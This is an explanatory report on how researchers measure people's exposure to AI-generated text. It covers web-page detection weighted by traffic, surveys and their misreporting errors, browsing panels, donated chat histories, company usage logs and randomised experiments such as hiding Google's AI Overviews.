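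Over the whole period Visokay and colleagues studied, the top tier held about 4% of pages but 30% of the PageRank. Combining these weights with the AI share in each tier suggests that a reader who clicks links at random would find AI text on roughly 16% to 21% of pages, compared with 23.6% when every page counts equally. The estimate is a range because they give exact shares for only some of the tiers. Real people arrive from search engines and apps and return to the same few sites, rather than clicking at random.

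Search results come closer to what people see. He, Ardi and colleagues sent 10,000 how-to questions to Bing in 2025 and examined the sites in the top 20 results. Of the sites they could classify, 13.6% were mostly AI-written, and about two thirds of the questions led to at least one such site. Few people click on a link in twentieth place, though, so these figures only measure what people could have opened.

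Weighting by views can also magnify detector errors. On English pages from before 2022, Pangram's open version wrongly flagged 7.9% in the most-viewed tier but 2.7% in the least-viewed. Weighting the raw flags by views would give the most weight to the pages that are wrongly flagged most often. Researchers therefore have to correct the flag rates for popular and obscure pages separately before weighting them by views.

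These estimates leave out much of what people read. Common Crawl does not reach pages behind a login or inside an app, which excludes many major social media platforms, and detectors are unreliable on texts as short as a typical post or comment. An archive of published pages also lacks the answers that chatbots and search engines generate on request. A person may read several AI Overviews a day, so people's exposure to AI text can exceed its share of published pages. The AI share of everything the average internet user reads could therefore be higher or lower than the 23.6% for web pages.

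Even perfect view counts would not show how AI text is distributed among readers. If AI text accounts for 1% of page views, everyone may be seeing it once in a hundred pages, or a small group may be reading little else while most people see none. These two cases could have very different effects, and telling them apart requires data on individual readers.

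## Whether people's own reports of exposure can be trusted

Asking people is the cheapest way to learn who encountered AI, but surveys often blur three questions: whether people used AI, whether they noticed it, and whether they were exposed to it. A woman who opens ChatGPT to plan a holiday has used AI. If she sees an AI Overview and recognises it, she has noticed AI. If she reads a newspaper article written by a language model and doesn't suspect it, she has been exposed to AI without using or noticing it.

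People's reports of their exposure to AI vary considerably with the question asked. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted in February 2026. About 49% said they ever use a chatbot. When asked whether they ever read AI summaries at the top of search results, which requires noticing them, 60% said yes and 10% were not sure. Asked for their impression of how often they "interact with" AI, a third said less than several times a week. Some of these people may encounter little AI, while others may encounter it daily without recognising it.

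### How well people report their own AI use

People should find it easier to report deliberate use than exposure they may not have noticed, so studies of use show roughly how accurate reports of exposure could be at best. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) pooled 44 studies that compared people's reports of their use of phones, social media and other digital media with logs of that use. The correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Differences in people's reports therefore accounted for about 14% of the variation in their logs.

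Average reports were also inaccurate. In 49 comparisons, the average report was within 5% of the average log only three times. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so researchers cannot correct the reports by scaling them all up or down. Logs have errors too, since some software counts an app running in the background as active use, but Parry and colleagues still consider logs the better measure.

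People's reports of their own AI use look about as weak. A 2025 study that compared survey answers with the browsing records of 499 students and 455 members of the public found a correlation of 0.329 between reported and recorded AI use. Browsing records leave out chatbot apps, so unrecorded app use may explain some of the mismatch.

People also misjudge what they use AI for. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, asked 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude which of eight roles they gave the chatbot in personal matters, such as making a decision for them, laying out options or editing a message. The participants then uploaded their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages, and a language model sorted the messages into the same roles. Only 12 of the 52 had correctly named their most frequent role, compared with the six or seven expected from random guessing.

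The errors made people look more independent than they were. As a group, participants ranked deciding for them third among the chatbot's roles, but it was the most common role in their histories. They ranked offering different perspectives second, but it came second to last. The pattern was the same when Cheng and colleagues looked only at the previous six months, the period participants had been asked to think about. Part of the mismatch could come from the sorting, because the language model agreed with each human checker on only a little over 70% of test messages. Yet 51 of the 52 participants accepted the analysis as accurate once they saw it.

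People's reports may be more accurate when they only have to say how much they use AI. Voncken (2025), in *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, compared survey answers with donated ChatGPT histories and concluded that surveys give a workable estimate of how much people use the tool, but tend to miss short, repeated or technical exchanges. Because the study compared groups and did not match each person's answers to their own history, it can show whether the overall distributions agree, but not whether the people who reported heavy use were the heavy users.

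### When people remember but would rather not say

Some misreporting is deliberate. *Underreporting of AI use* surveyed 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers', on the theory that people are more candid about others than about themselves. The students reported a rate of use about 30 percentage points higher for their peers than for themselves. The public broadcaster KQED noted that the students may have concealed their own use, overestimated their peers', or both.

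A list experiment asks people about themselves instead of relying on guesses about their peers. Researchers give a random half of the sample a list of harmless activities and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one. Everybody says how many of the activities apply to them, but not which. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of people have done the sensitive activity, though nobody has had to admit it. Nguyen and Goto (2024) used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* and estimated that the share who had cheated with AI was almost three times the share who admitted it when asked directly.

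However well the method protects people's privacy, it is of no use for exposure that they never noticed.

### Recording what people browse

A metered panel is a sample of people who agree to let software record their browsing, so researchers do not have to rely on participants' memories. For the Pew Research Center report *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2025) bought the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults, covering about 2.5 million page visits.

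The records included the address of each Google search page but not its contents. Pew therefore ran the same searches again between 7 and 17 April and checked whether an AI summary appeared. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports that 12,593 of 68,879 unique searches, or 18%, produced an AI summary. About 58% of the 900 people had made at least one such search during the month.

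Together, these two percentages show that exposure was spread unevenly. The panel averaged about 77 searches per person. If everyone had searched that often, and each search had an 18% chance of producing a summary, almost everyone would have encountered at least one. Even someone who searched only five times would have had a 63% chance of encountering one. Many members of the panel must therefore have searched Google very little on their tracked browsers, or mostly for things that did not bring up a summary.

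Even these records do not show exactly what people saw. Google may have shown a summary in March but not when Pew repeated the search in April, or the reverse. People may also not have read a summary that was on the page. These errors probably matter less for the overall 18% than for deciding whether a given person saw a summary on a given day.

Better exposure data do not remove confounding either. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one. But the searches also differed, since a summary appeared for 60% of searches beginning with a question word such as "who" or "why" and for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types "facebook" wants to visit a website, while someone who asks when the clocks change may need only a sentence. Some of the gap in clicks might therefore exist without summaries,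 which is why researchers have also run an experiment that hides AI Overviews at random.

### What a metered panel misses

The Pew panel covered browsers on phones and computers, but not what people saw inside apps. It also missed work computers and other devices without the tracking software, pages behind a login, and personalised feeds such as TikTok's. In March 2025, 13% of the panel visited the website of a chatbot or another generative AI tool, while a third of adults had told Pew in August 2024 that they had used a chatbot at some point. This gap doesn't show that people exaggerated their use, because the survey covered any past use, while the panel covered one month and excluded apps.

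People who refuse tracking are harder to account for than missing devices. Chapekis and colleagues started from 1,254 people who had already agreed to install the software and had answered a pilot survey in 2023. By March 2025, only 900 remained in the sample, because some had left and others had declined to let the company share their individual records or had not been active that month. Pew weighted the sample to match the population on age, education, party, frequency of internet use and other traits, but not on attitudes to privacy. In the 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 54% of people who do not use chatbots said worry about their personal information was a major reason they don't. If such people also refuse tracking software, a panel will contain too few people who avoid AI, and weighting by age or education may not fix this.

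Panels are also small. The Pew panel had only 91 members under 30, so estimates for that group had a margin of error of 13.7 percentage points. Comparing young people who saw AI summaries with those who did not would reveal only very large differences in an outcome.

### Comparing the panel with surveys

Surveys give broadly similar estimates of how many people see AI summaries. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 adults in August 2025 for *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, and 65% said they came across the summaries at least sometimes, 17% said rarely or never, and 13% weren't sure. In Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 61% of Americans said they had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week. The panel's figure was 58%, although it covered a whole month, only Google, and an earlier time of year.

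Similar totals do not show that individual answers are right, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose 60 of 100 people saw a summary. Of these, 48 say they did and 12 say they did not. Of the 40 who did not see one, 12 say they did. Then 60 people report seeing a summary, which matches the true number, even though 24 of the 100 answered incorrectly.

Some people seem to report exposure they did not have. In France, 29% of respondents in the Reuters Institute survey said they had seen an AI search answer in the past week, although as far as the institute knew, Google had not yet launched AI Overviews there. If no respondent in France had seen one, the question's specificity there would have been 0.71. The real specificity is probably higher, because other search engines such as Bing also produce AI answers.

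Differences between groups are hard to interpret for the same reason. In Pew's August 2025 survey, 62% of adults under 30 said they saw AI summaries often or extremely often, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Younger people may see more summaries because they phrase more of their searches as questions, or they may be better at recognising them. The survey alone cannot separate a difference in exposure from a difference in noticing. A study that used these answers to explain why young and old people differ in some opinion could mistake familiarity with AI for an effect of AI.

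### Asking people for their chat histories

In data donation, people export their own records from a service and give them to researchers. This covers apps and logged-in services that a browser panel misses, and the records can go back years. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) used the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, with 202,590 conversations going back to December 2022. Donors for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) obtained their histories through the right of access under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They also filled in a survey, so researchers could study their behavior together with their personal characteristics.

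ChatGPT's export includes information about the models that answered, so a donated history may also show researchers when a person moved from one model to another, even if the person didn't know and so could not have reported it. But chat histories record almost only personal exposure. *How People Use ChatGPT* notes that its data leave out people who reach AI mainly through search engines or an assistant inside WhatsApp. Chat histories also don't show whether AI was used to write a newspaper article the person read or to prepare a doctor's advice.

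Donating takes effort and trust, and many people drop out. Of the 932 people who started the screening survey by Cheng and colleagues, 139 were eligible to donate and 52 finished. Those 52 may differ from the rest, though how much donors differ seems to depend on the service. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, were more likely to agree to donate their conversations if they had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves or were single. The researchers adjusted for this with a statistical model of who donates, but the adjustment works only if the model accurately captures why people donate.

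Donors and non-donors looked more alike in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). The median number of ChatGPT conversations per day was 0.252 among donors and 0.259 among non-donors. Both groups were established ChatGPT users taking part in research, so the comparison does not show how donors differ from the general population.

### How misreporting shrinks an effect

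Suppose researchers compare an outcome between people who say they were exposed and people who say they were not. Each group then contains some people who belong in the other. Two quantities describe how badly they are mixed:

- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people reporting exposure who really were exposed.
- The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of people reporting no exposure who really were unexposed.

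Let the outcome average m among the unexposed and m + d among the exposed, where d is the true effect. Among people who report exposure, a share PPV carries the extra d, so their average is m + PPV × d. Among people who report none, a share 1 − NPV was exposed all the same, so their average is m + (1 − NPV) × d. Subtracting one from the other gives

observed difference = true effect × (PPV + NPV − 1)

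If reports are perfect, both values are 1 and the study measures the full effect. If reports are unrelated to exposure, the factor is zero and so is the measured effect, however large the study. The formula assumes that there is no confounding and that reporting errors don't depend on the outcome.

Take 1,000 people, of whom 600 were exposed. Let the sensitivity of the survey question be 0.40, so that 40% of exposed people report it, and its specificity 0.80, so that 80% of unexposed people correctly say they were not exposed. The answers then look like this:

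| | Report exposure | Report no exposure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really exposed | 240 | 360 | 600 |
| Really unexposed | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

The PPV is 240 / 320 = 0.75 and the NPV is 320 / 680 = 0.47. The true effect is therefore multiplied by 0.75 + 0.47 − 1 = 0.22, so an effect of 10 percentage points appears as about 2.2 points. Most of this shrinkage comes from the group that reports no exposure, because more than half of its members were exposed. Detecting the smaller effect would take more than twenty times as many people as detecting the full one.

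The damage depends on how common the exposure is as well as on the quality of the answers. This table shows how large a true 10-point effect would appear:

| Sensitivity and specificity | 10% exposed | 30% exposed | 60% exposed | 90% exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.80 | 1.0 points | 2.2 points | 2.2 points | 0.8 points |
| 0.80 and 0.70 | 2.0 points | 4.2 points | 5.0 points | 2.4 points |
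| 0.95 and 0.95 | 6.7 points | 8.7 points | 8.9 points | 6.7 points |

The middle row at 60% exposure is the earlier example, in which the survey got the total exactly right but would still miss half of the effect. The right-hand column shows what will happen as AI spreads and nearly everyone is exposed. Most people who say they were not exposed will be wrong, so comparisons based on people's answers will tend towards zero even if the questions get no worse.

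Researchers can correct the reported share of exposed people using only the sensitivity and specificity of the reports, as with a text detector. They can also correct the effect by dividing the observed difference by the factor by which misreporting shrinks it, but this enlarges the random error too. If the factor were 0.22 and the survey found a difference of 2.2 points with a margin of 3 points either way, the corrected estimate would be 10 points with a margin of almost 14.

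### When errors depend on the outcome

Misreporting can make AI appear to have an effect when it has none, if people's answers depend on the outcome under study. Researchers sometimes treat misreporting as harmless because they assume it can only make an effect look smaller. Suppose the outcome is distrust of technology companies, 40% of people are distrustful, and exposure to AI has no effect on distrust. Distrustful people look out for AI, so 60% of them report exposure when they were exposed and 30% report it when they were not. Among everyone else, the figures are 30% and 10%. If 60% of each group is exposed, 59% of people who report exposure are distrustful, compared with 31% of those who report none, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that AI raises distrust by 28 points.

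Errors can also hide an effect or reverse it. Suppose 60% of people see AI summaries that raise the share of them holding some opinion from 30% to 40%, but people who hold the opinion tend to forget where they got it. Among exposed people, 20% of those who hold the opinion report seeing a summary, compared with 50% of those who do not. Among unexposed people, 20% wrongly report seeing one, whatever their opinion. Then 23% of people who report exposure hold the opinion, compared with 42% of those who report none, so the summaries appear to have made the opinion less common.

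There is evidence of such links for older technology. Parry and colleagues cite a study in which the size of people's errors in reporting their digital media use was related to their well-being. A survey relating reported chatbot use to loneliness or anxiety could have the same problem. To detect it, researchers would need to compare the errors of people with different outcomes, because the correlation between reports and logs and the overall PPV and NPV don't show whether errors differ by outcome.

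### What surveys are still needed for

Surveys are still necessary because a company can count its users but cannot tell from its records what share of a country's adults never use any chatbot. According to Gottfried and colleagues, about half of American adults and roughly three quarters of those aged 65 and over never use one. Researchers need these figures to convert an effect among users into an effect on the whole population.

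Surveys also help explain why some people are absent from the data. Among non-users, 60% named lack of interest as a major reason, 45% distrusted the accuracy of chatbots, and 29% did not know how to use them. People who do not know how to use a chatbot may differ in health, income and politics from people who distrust one, so these answers help researchers decide which differences to adjust for. National surveys also have gaps. The 87% response rate in the 2026 survey covers only people who were already in Pew's standing panel. Counting everyone who declined to join or dropped out earlier, the response rate was 3%.

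Some outcomes, such as trust, worry and loneliness, are states of mind, so researchers have to ask people about them. But asking people how they feel is different from asking what AI did to them. When 61% of chatbot users say that chatbots help their productivity, they are reporting a belief, because they have not seen how productive they would have been without one.

### Wording questions and checking the answers

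A good questionnaire asks about use and noticing separately and names the specific AI feature. The polling company Verasight asked how often people had seen an AI-generated summary at the top of their search results in the past seven days, and mentioned that the label might read "AI Overview". A stated period and a familiar label give people something specific to recall, and a screenshot would help further. People also need a way to say that they are not sure. If researchers counted the 13% who gave that answer in Pew's 2025 survey as unexposed, they would be recording an answer those people did not give.

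Surveys can sometimes measure exposure better by asking what people did, without mentioning AI. People may not know whether they read an AI summary about back pain, but many will remember looking up back pain on Google last week. Researchers can then find out how often such searches produced a summary during that period. This gives a probability of exposure rather than a yes or no, and it doesn't depend on people recognising AI.

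Questions about outcomes should come before questions about AI. In the email experiment described earlier, mentioning that a chatbot might have written a message lowered people's opinion of the sender, and an early question about AI could bias later answers in the same way. Asking about a decoy, such as a feature that does not exist or has not reached the country, also helps. The share of people who claim to have seen it gives a rough idea of how many false reports to expect, as the French answers did by accident.

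The most useful check is to link some respondents' answers to records. Researchers can ask everyone in the survey for permission to use browsing data or a chat export, then estimate PPV and NPV from those who agree. In the example above, linking 1,000 people would give an estimated factor of 0.22, with a margin of about 0.06. The corrected effect could then be between 8 and 14 points, even before allowing for chance in the main survey. Researchers should also calculate the errors separately for people with and without the outcome, which needs a larger linked sample.

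Researchers can do this linking without reading anyone's conversations. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, a language model sorted participants' messages, and participants then shared a file containing only labels, dates and totals, which they could inspect first. The company providing the language model processed the conversation text, but the researchers did not receive it. Records from a person's own devices cannot show that a doctor or accountant consulted a chatbot, so researchers need records from the professional's side for that.

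## What company logs can and cannot show

AI companies have better records of AI use than any survey or panel can provide. Their logs store what users typed and what the system answered, can cover hundreds of millions of people, and don't depend on anyone's memory. The logs show in detail what people ask AI to do, but they show much less about what difference the answers make, and almost nothing about the people who later read AI text without knowing it.

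### How a log study works

Nobody can read millions of private conversations, and most users would not want a researcher to try. Companies therefore have a language model read a sample and publish only totals. One well-documented system is Anthropic Insights, which Anthropic uses to study how people use its chatbot, Claude. The company introduced it under an earlier name in *Clio* (2024). In 2026 three outside research groups designed their own studies with it, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the procedure:

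1. Draw a sample. Each group's study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

2. Ask fixed questions. Claude reads every conversation and answers the same researcher-written questions about it, such as what task the user is working on or whether Claude pushes back at any point.

3. Group the answers. Software counts the answers to multiple-choice and numerical questions. It sorts open-ended answers into clusters with similar meanings, and Claude writes a name and description for each cluster.

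4. Drop small groups. The system removes clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts, or merges them with others, so that a description doesn't point to a recognisable person.

5. Release the totals. Anthropic staff check the descriptions. The researchers then receive them with the number of conversations in each cluster, but never see a conversation.

A study like this can show things that users would struggle to report. One of the three groups, a Stanford University lab, found that people delegated consequential work in over half of the conversations, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Anthropic reports that this was most common when people wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions.

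### How the totals can mislead

Claude will answer any question about a conversation, even when the conversation gives no basis for an answer. In Anthropic's example, the question is about each user's attitude to running, and Claude might decide that a person who asked for book recommendations dislikes running because reading is a stationary activity. This error does more damage when the question is about harm. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation and don't allow the answer "nothing", every conversation ends up in a cluster that describes a problem.

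Letting Claude answer "nothing" helps, but false alarms still inflate the count of rare problems, as they do with text detectors. If 2% of conversations contain a problem, and Claude catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the others, it will report problems in 6.7% of conversations. The correction used for text detectors works here too, but only if someone who can read the conversations measures Claude's error rates.

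The cluster descriptions also tend to exaggerate harm. Anthropic instructs Claude to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps the company find misuse, and Claude itself tends to name a problem. It can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without hedging "overconfidence".

The published accuracy figures do not cover judgements about Claude's behaviour or the user's feelings. When Anthropic checked the system by hand for the 2024 paper, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their cluster, but that check only used questions about the topic of a conversation.

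Even for topics, the size of an open-ended cluster is partly arbitrary. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and a run can split one topic among several. Each conversation goes into a single cluster, although Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat website, span several topics. The company recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to see what each category contains.

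Researchers normally catch a badly worded question by comparing the answers with the conversations. The outside groups could not do this with Claude users' conversations, so they tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld all the results for one question asked by a group at the University of Oxford because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had made the descriptions misleading.

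### Public collections and their skews

WildChat differs from ordinary traffic because its users agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access to ChatGPT models. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, offered this access through the website Hugging Face. The first release holds 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), and a larger release continues to July 2025. The offer probably appealed most to people who wanted a lot of free text and did not mind having it recorded.

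Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, found that more than a third of the English conversations in the first release involved fiction, including fan fiction, role play and erotica. Heavy users produced much of it, including one who had more than 30 similar conversations about a time-travelling news editor. The share of conversations about a topic is therefore a poor guide to the share of users who discuss it. If one user in 100 has 50 conversations about fiction and the other 99 have one each about something else, fiction makes up 34% of conversations, but only 1% of users discuss it.

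People who know that researchers will read their conversations may also behave differently. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, tried to avoid this by collecting 142,808 conversations that people had shared through public links on five chatbot services. These users decided to share only after having the conversations, but they also chose which ones to share. An OpenAI moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. This may be because ShareChat's users are politer or because they don't share their rude conversations.

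Reweighting a skewed collection until its topics match those of real traffic may not be enough to correct it. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a classifier to recognise which of seven public collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. They then took three pairs of collections and selected conversations so that both collections in each pair had the same mix of tasks, topics, follow-ups and lengths. The classifier's accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points and stayed between 75% and 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. It therefore relied mostly on differences that researchers don't usually adjust for.

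Researchers can also pool existing collections of conversations. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, which researchers at Stanford, MIT and other institutions set up as an independent source alongside company reports. It combines 24,521 conversations from seven earlier datasets, in which 5,000 people used 52 models between 2023 and 2025. Pooling broadens the range of models and users, but the datasets' biases cancel only if they happen to point in opposite directions. All seven also lack people who would refuse to share their conversations.

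Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* has the advantage of following known people over time. It draws on 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, shared by a panel of 73,852 people in the United States. Its members also volunteered, but researchers can at least compare their ages and other characteristics with those of the population.

### What the companies' own reports cover

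Company reports do not depend on recruiting volunteers, but each covers only part of the company's traffic. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated set of statistics, covers free and paid individual plans. The Anthropic pilot was similarly limited.

| Source | Whose conversations | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Signals data | ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts, July 2024 to September 2026 | Enterprise accounts and Codex, a coding tool |
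| Anthropic's 2026 pilot | Free, Pro and Max accounts, April to May 2026 | Team, Enterprise and API customers; Claude Code users who had not let Anthropic use their data to improve its models |
| WildChat | People who accepted free access in return for sharing | People who used ChatGPT only through their own accounts |
| ShareChat | People who posted public links, April 2023 to October 2025 | Every conversation that people kept private |
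| *State of the Prompt* | An opt-in ChatGPT panel in the United States | People who declined, other countries and other chatbots |

The company data in the table exclude business traffic, so they leave out many of the conversations most likely to affect people who don't know about them. A hospital or a newspaper group is likely to have a business account, and a shop's customer-service assistant usually uses a model through an API, which lets companies build the model into their own products. OpenAI publishes separate figures on organisations, and acknowledges that its data on individuals probably underrepresent business and technical use.

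Companies may also filter conversations by content. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), an Anthropic study of the work people bring to Claude, kept only conversations that Claude judged to "possibly" involve an occupational task. A conversation about a divorce could be excluded. The resulting percentages describe only the conversations that remain. If half of all conversations are excluded, a task that makes up 20% of the rest is only 10% of the total. The study's main analyses also covered only 16 to 23 December 2024, which may not have been a typical week for work.

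Comparing two companies' reports is harder still. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, puts coding help at 4.6% in the current Signals data. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an Anthropic report that puts computer and mathematical tasks at 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026. Claude may well attract more programmers, but the two categories differ, and OpenAI leaves out its main coding tool. OpenAI also counts messages, while Anthropic counts conversations. If nine people each ask one question about cooking and a tenth sends eleven messages about code in one conversation, coding makes up 10% of the conversations and 55% of the messages.

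Different categories can also make similar behaviour look different. Practical advice is the largest use of ChatGPT in OpenAI's data, at 28.1% of requests, while health is the largest subject in the Rutgers data, at about one conversation in ten. Both can be true because OpenAI's practical advice category can include health questions. OpenAI's researchers tested the classifier for their 2025 usage study against human labels on WildChat conversations, so their check may have the same weakness that Anthropic's partners encountered.

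A fall in writing's share of ChatGPT requests doesn't mean that ChatGPT now produces less text for other people to read. That share fell from 34% to 21% between July 2024 and September 2026, but the number of writing requests rose if total requests grew by more than about 62% (34 / 21 = 1.62), as they almost certainly did. Measured trends can also change from one data release to the next. Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Data* that the October 2026 figures show a smaller rise in information-seeking than OpenAI's earlier data did.

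### Missing comparisons, outcomes and readers

Everyone in an AI company's usage log used AI, so even a complete log has no unexposed group. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it used Anthropic Insights to estimate how much time Claude saves programmers. The logs could show how long a task took with Claude, but not how long it would have taken without it. METR had Claude guess the missing time, and found that such guesses correlated with the times developers had needed in an earlier study.

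That correlation is encouraging, but estimates can rank tasks correctly and still all be too high. Suppose a task takes 40 minutes with Claude and would have taken 60 without it. If Claude's estimate for the task without AI is 120 minutes, the estimated saving is 80 minutes instead of 20. The programmer might also never have attempted the task without AI, in which case "time saved" doesn't describe the effect.

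Comparing users within the log brings back confounding. The Oxford group found that people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warmer. The warmth may have improved their mood, or Claude may have replied more warmly to people who were already cheerful.

Logs also rarely record what happened after the conversation. If a woman asks a chatbot about a clause in a rental contract, the log does not show whether she then signed the contract or lost her deposit. The Stanford lab concluded that people usually adapt Claude's output rather than use it word for word, but if someone copies an answer and leaves, the log does not record the copying. Anthropic also drew a fresh random sample for each study and did not support following the same users over time, so the three groups could not check how anybody fared a month later. Combining donated chat histories with surveys can fill some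 of this gap, but for far fewer people.

The most serious gap in company logs, for measuring hidden exposure, is that they do not show what happens to text after it leaves the chat. Gupta and colleagues do not know whether users read the stories in WildChat alone, sent them to friends or published them on fan-fiction sites. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, documents and reports were the main output of 15% of conversations, and many of these were presumably meant for somebody else. An email to one friend and a newsletter to 5,000 subscribers each appear in a log as one conversation, with no record of the subscribers, who are the people with hidden exposure.

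### Estimating effects from the randomness in AI answers

Company logs contain no comparison group without AI, but they do allow comparisons between different AI answers. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so two people with the same kind of question can receive different kinds of answer by chance. Neither knows that another answer was possible. Susan Athey, Guido Imbens and Zoe Ji show in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* how to treat each answer as an experiment on one person.

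An ordinary log might contain the answer a person saw and some outcome, such as what they did next. The method also needs a record of another answer the system could have shown that person instead, and of how likely the system was to show one answer compared with the other.

Suppose 1,200 people ask a chatbot about back pain. Some answers are cautious and advise seeing a doctor, while others are reassuring and suggest waiting. For each person, the system drafts two answers and shows one of them at random. The outcome is whether the person returns within a week to ask for help booking an appointment.

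| The two drafts | People | Asked about booking after a cautious answer | Asked about booking after a reassuring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 400 | 240 of 400 (60%) | – |
| Both reassuring | 400 | – | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| One of each | 400 | 60 of 200 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Everyone | 1,200 | 300 of 600 (50%) | 80 of 600 (13%) |

An analyst who looked only at the answers people saw would find interest in seeing a doctor at 50% after cautious answers and 13% after other answers, and conclude that cautious answers raise interest by 37 percentage points. Most of this gap is confounding, because people who describe severe pain get two cautious drafts, and many of them would have wanted a doctor anyway.

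The method uses only the 400 people whose drafts differed. They were randomly assigned one of their two drafts, so the 200 who received the cautious one are comparable with the 200 who received the reassuring one. The effect for them is 30% − 20% = 10 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The other 800 people could not have received a different style of answer, so their data can't be used to estimate the effect of style. Counting their effects as zero would wrongly shrink the estimate to 3.3 points.

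The unseen drafts also provide a placebo test. Among the 600 people who saw a cautious answer, 60% of those whose unseen draft was also cautious asked about booking, compared with 30% of those whose unseen draft was reassuring. An unseen draft cannot have influenced anyone, so this gap must come from differences between the people. The simple comparison is therefore confounded.

The method works only if the system chose between the drafts in each pair at random, with known odds. Researchers then do not need to know how ill each person was, because both drafts were possible answers to the same person. This condition is not met if the system shows whichever draft it predicts the user will like, or if the recorded alternative would never have been shown because the system always ranks it second.

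The odds of seeing each draft don't have to be equal. Suppose the system shows the cautious draft to 80% of older people whose drafts differ and to 50% of younger ones. Older people would be overrepresented among those who saw a cautious answer. Researchers can correct this by weighting each person by one divided by the probability of the answer they received. Out of 100 older people, the 80 who saw the cautious draft count 1.25 times each and the 20 who saw the other draft count five times each, so each group represents 100 people.

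If a company did not record alternative answers, researchers can sometimes recreate them by running the same model again on the saved question. Suppose a person received a reassuring answer, and it takes 20 reruns to produce five more reassuring ones. The estimated weight for that person is 20 / 5 = 4, which corresponds to about a one in four probability of a reassuring answer. Researchers have to drop questions that almost always produce the same style of answer, because the few exceptions would receive very large weights.

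The reruns must use the same model version, instructions and randomness settings as the original conversation. Athey, Imbens and Ji note that model providers have kept most, but not all, older versions available. Researchers can also test whether the reruns match the original system by checking the answers people originally received. Among people whose reruns are cautious about 70% of the time, about 70% should have originally received a cautious answer.

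Even when the assumption holds, the 10 points combine the effect of caution with the effects of whatever else tends to come with it in that chatbot's answers, which may include greater length or a colder tone. The combined estimate is useful for a company deciding whether to steer its chatbot towards more cautious answers of the kind it already writes. A psychologist who wants to isolate caution could compare only pairs of drafts of the same length and tone, which leaves fewer people to study.

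The method could show whether a chatbot's political slant, flattery or choice of facts affects users who don't suspect that the answer could have been different. But it works only if someone recorded the outcome. It also compares one AI answer with another, so it cannot show what the same people would have done without an AI answer.

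## Randomised experiments that add or remove AI without telling people which

To find out what people would have done without AI, experimenters have to give it to some people at random and withhold it from the rest. There are two main ways to do this without telling participants which group they are in.

Outside researchers can run these experiments with a browser extension, a small program that changes web pages after they reach a person's computer. Volunteers install the extension, and it hides or replaces AI content for a random part of the group. The researchers don't need the website's cooperation, because the website sends everyone the same pages. But the extension can only remove AI content that it can recognise, such as an AI Overview, which has its own box on the page. It would miss an AI-written newspaper article that looks like any other article.

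A company can experiment on its own users, including those who would never volunteer. It can withhold a feature from a random share of users (perhaps 1%), called a holdout group, and compare them with everyone else for months. This also works for background AI that a browser extension could not detect. However, the company decides what to test and what to publish. Tech Policy Press' *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency* argues that such experiments give regulators the strongest evidence about a platform's design, but notes that large platforms rarely publish the results.

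### Hiding Google's AI Overviews

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) used a browser extension to test whether AI Overviews reduce visits to other websites. In January 2026 they recruited Americans through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine, Chrome as their only browser, and their computer for more than filling in surveys. The extension then checked that in the previous 20 days they had visited Google at least 10 times, visited at least 25 different websites, and been active on at least 10 days.

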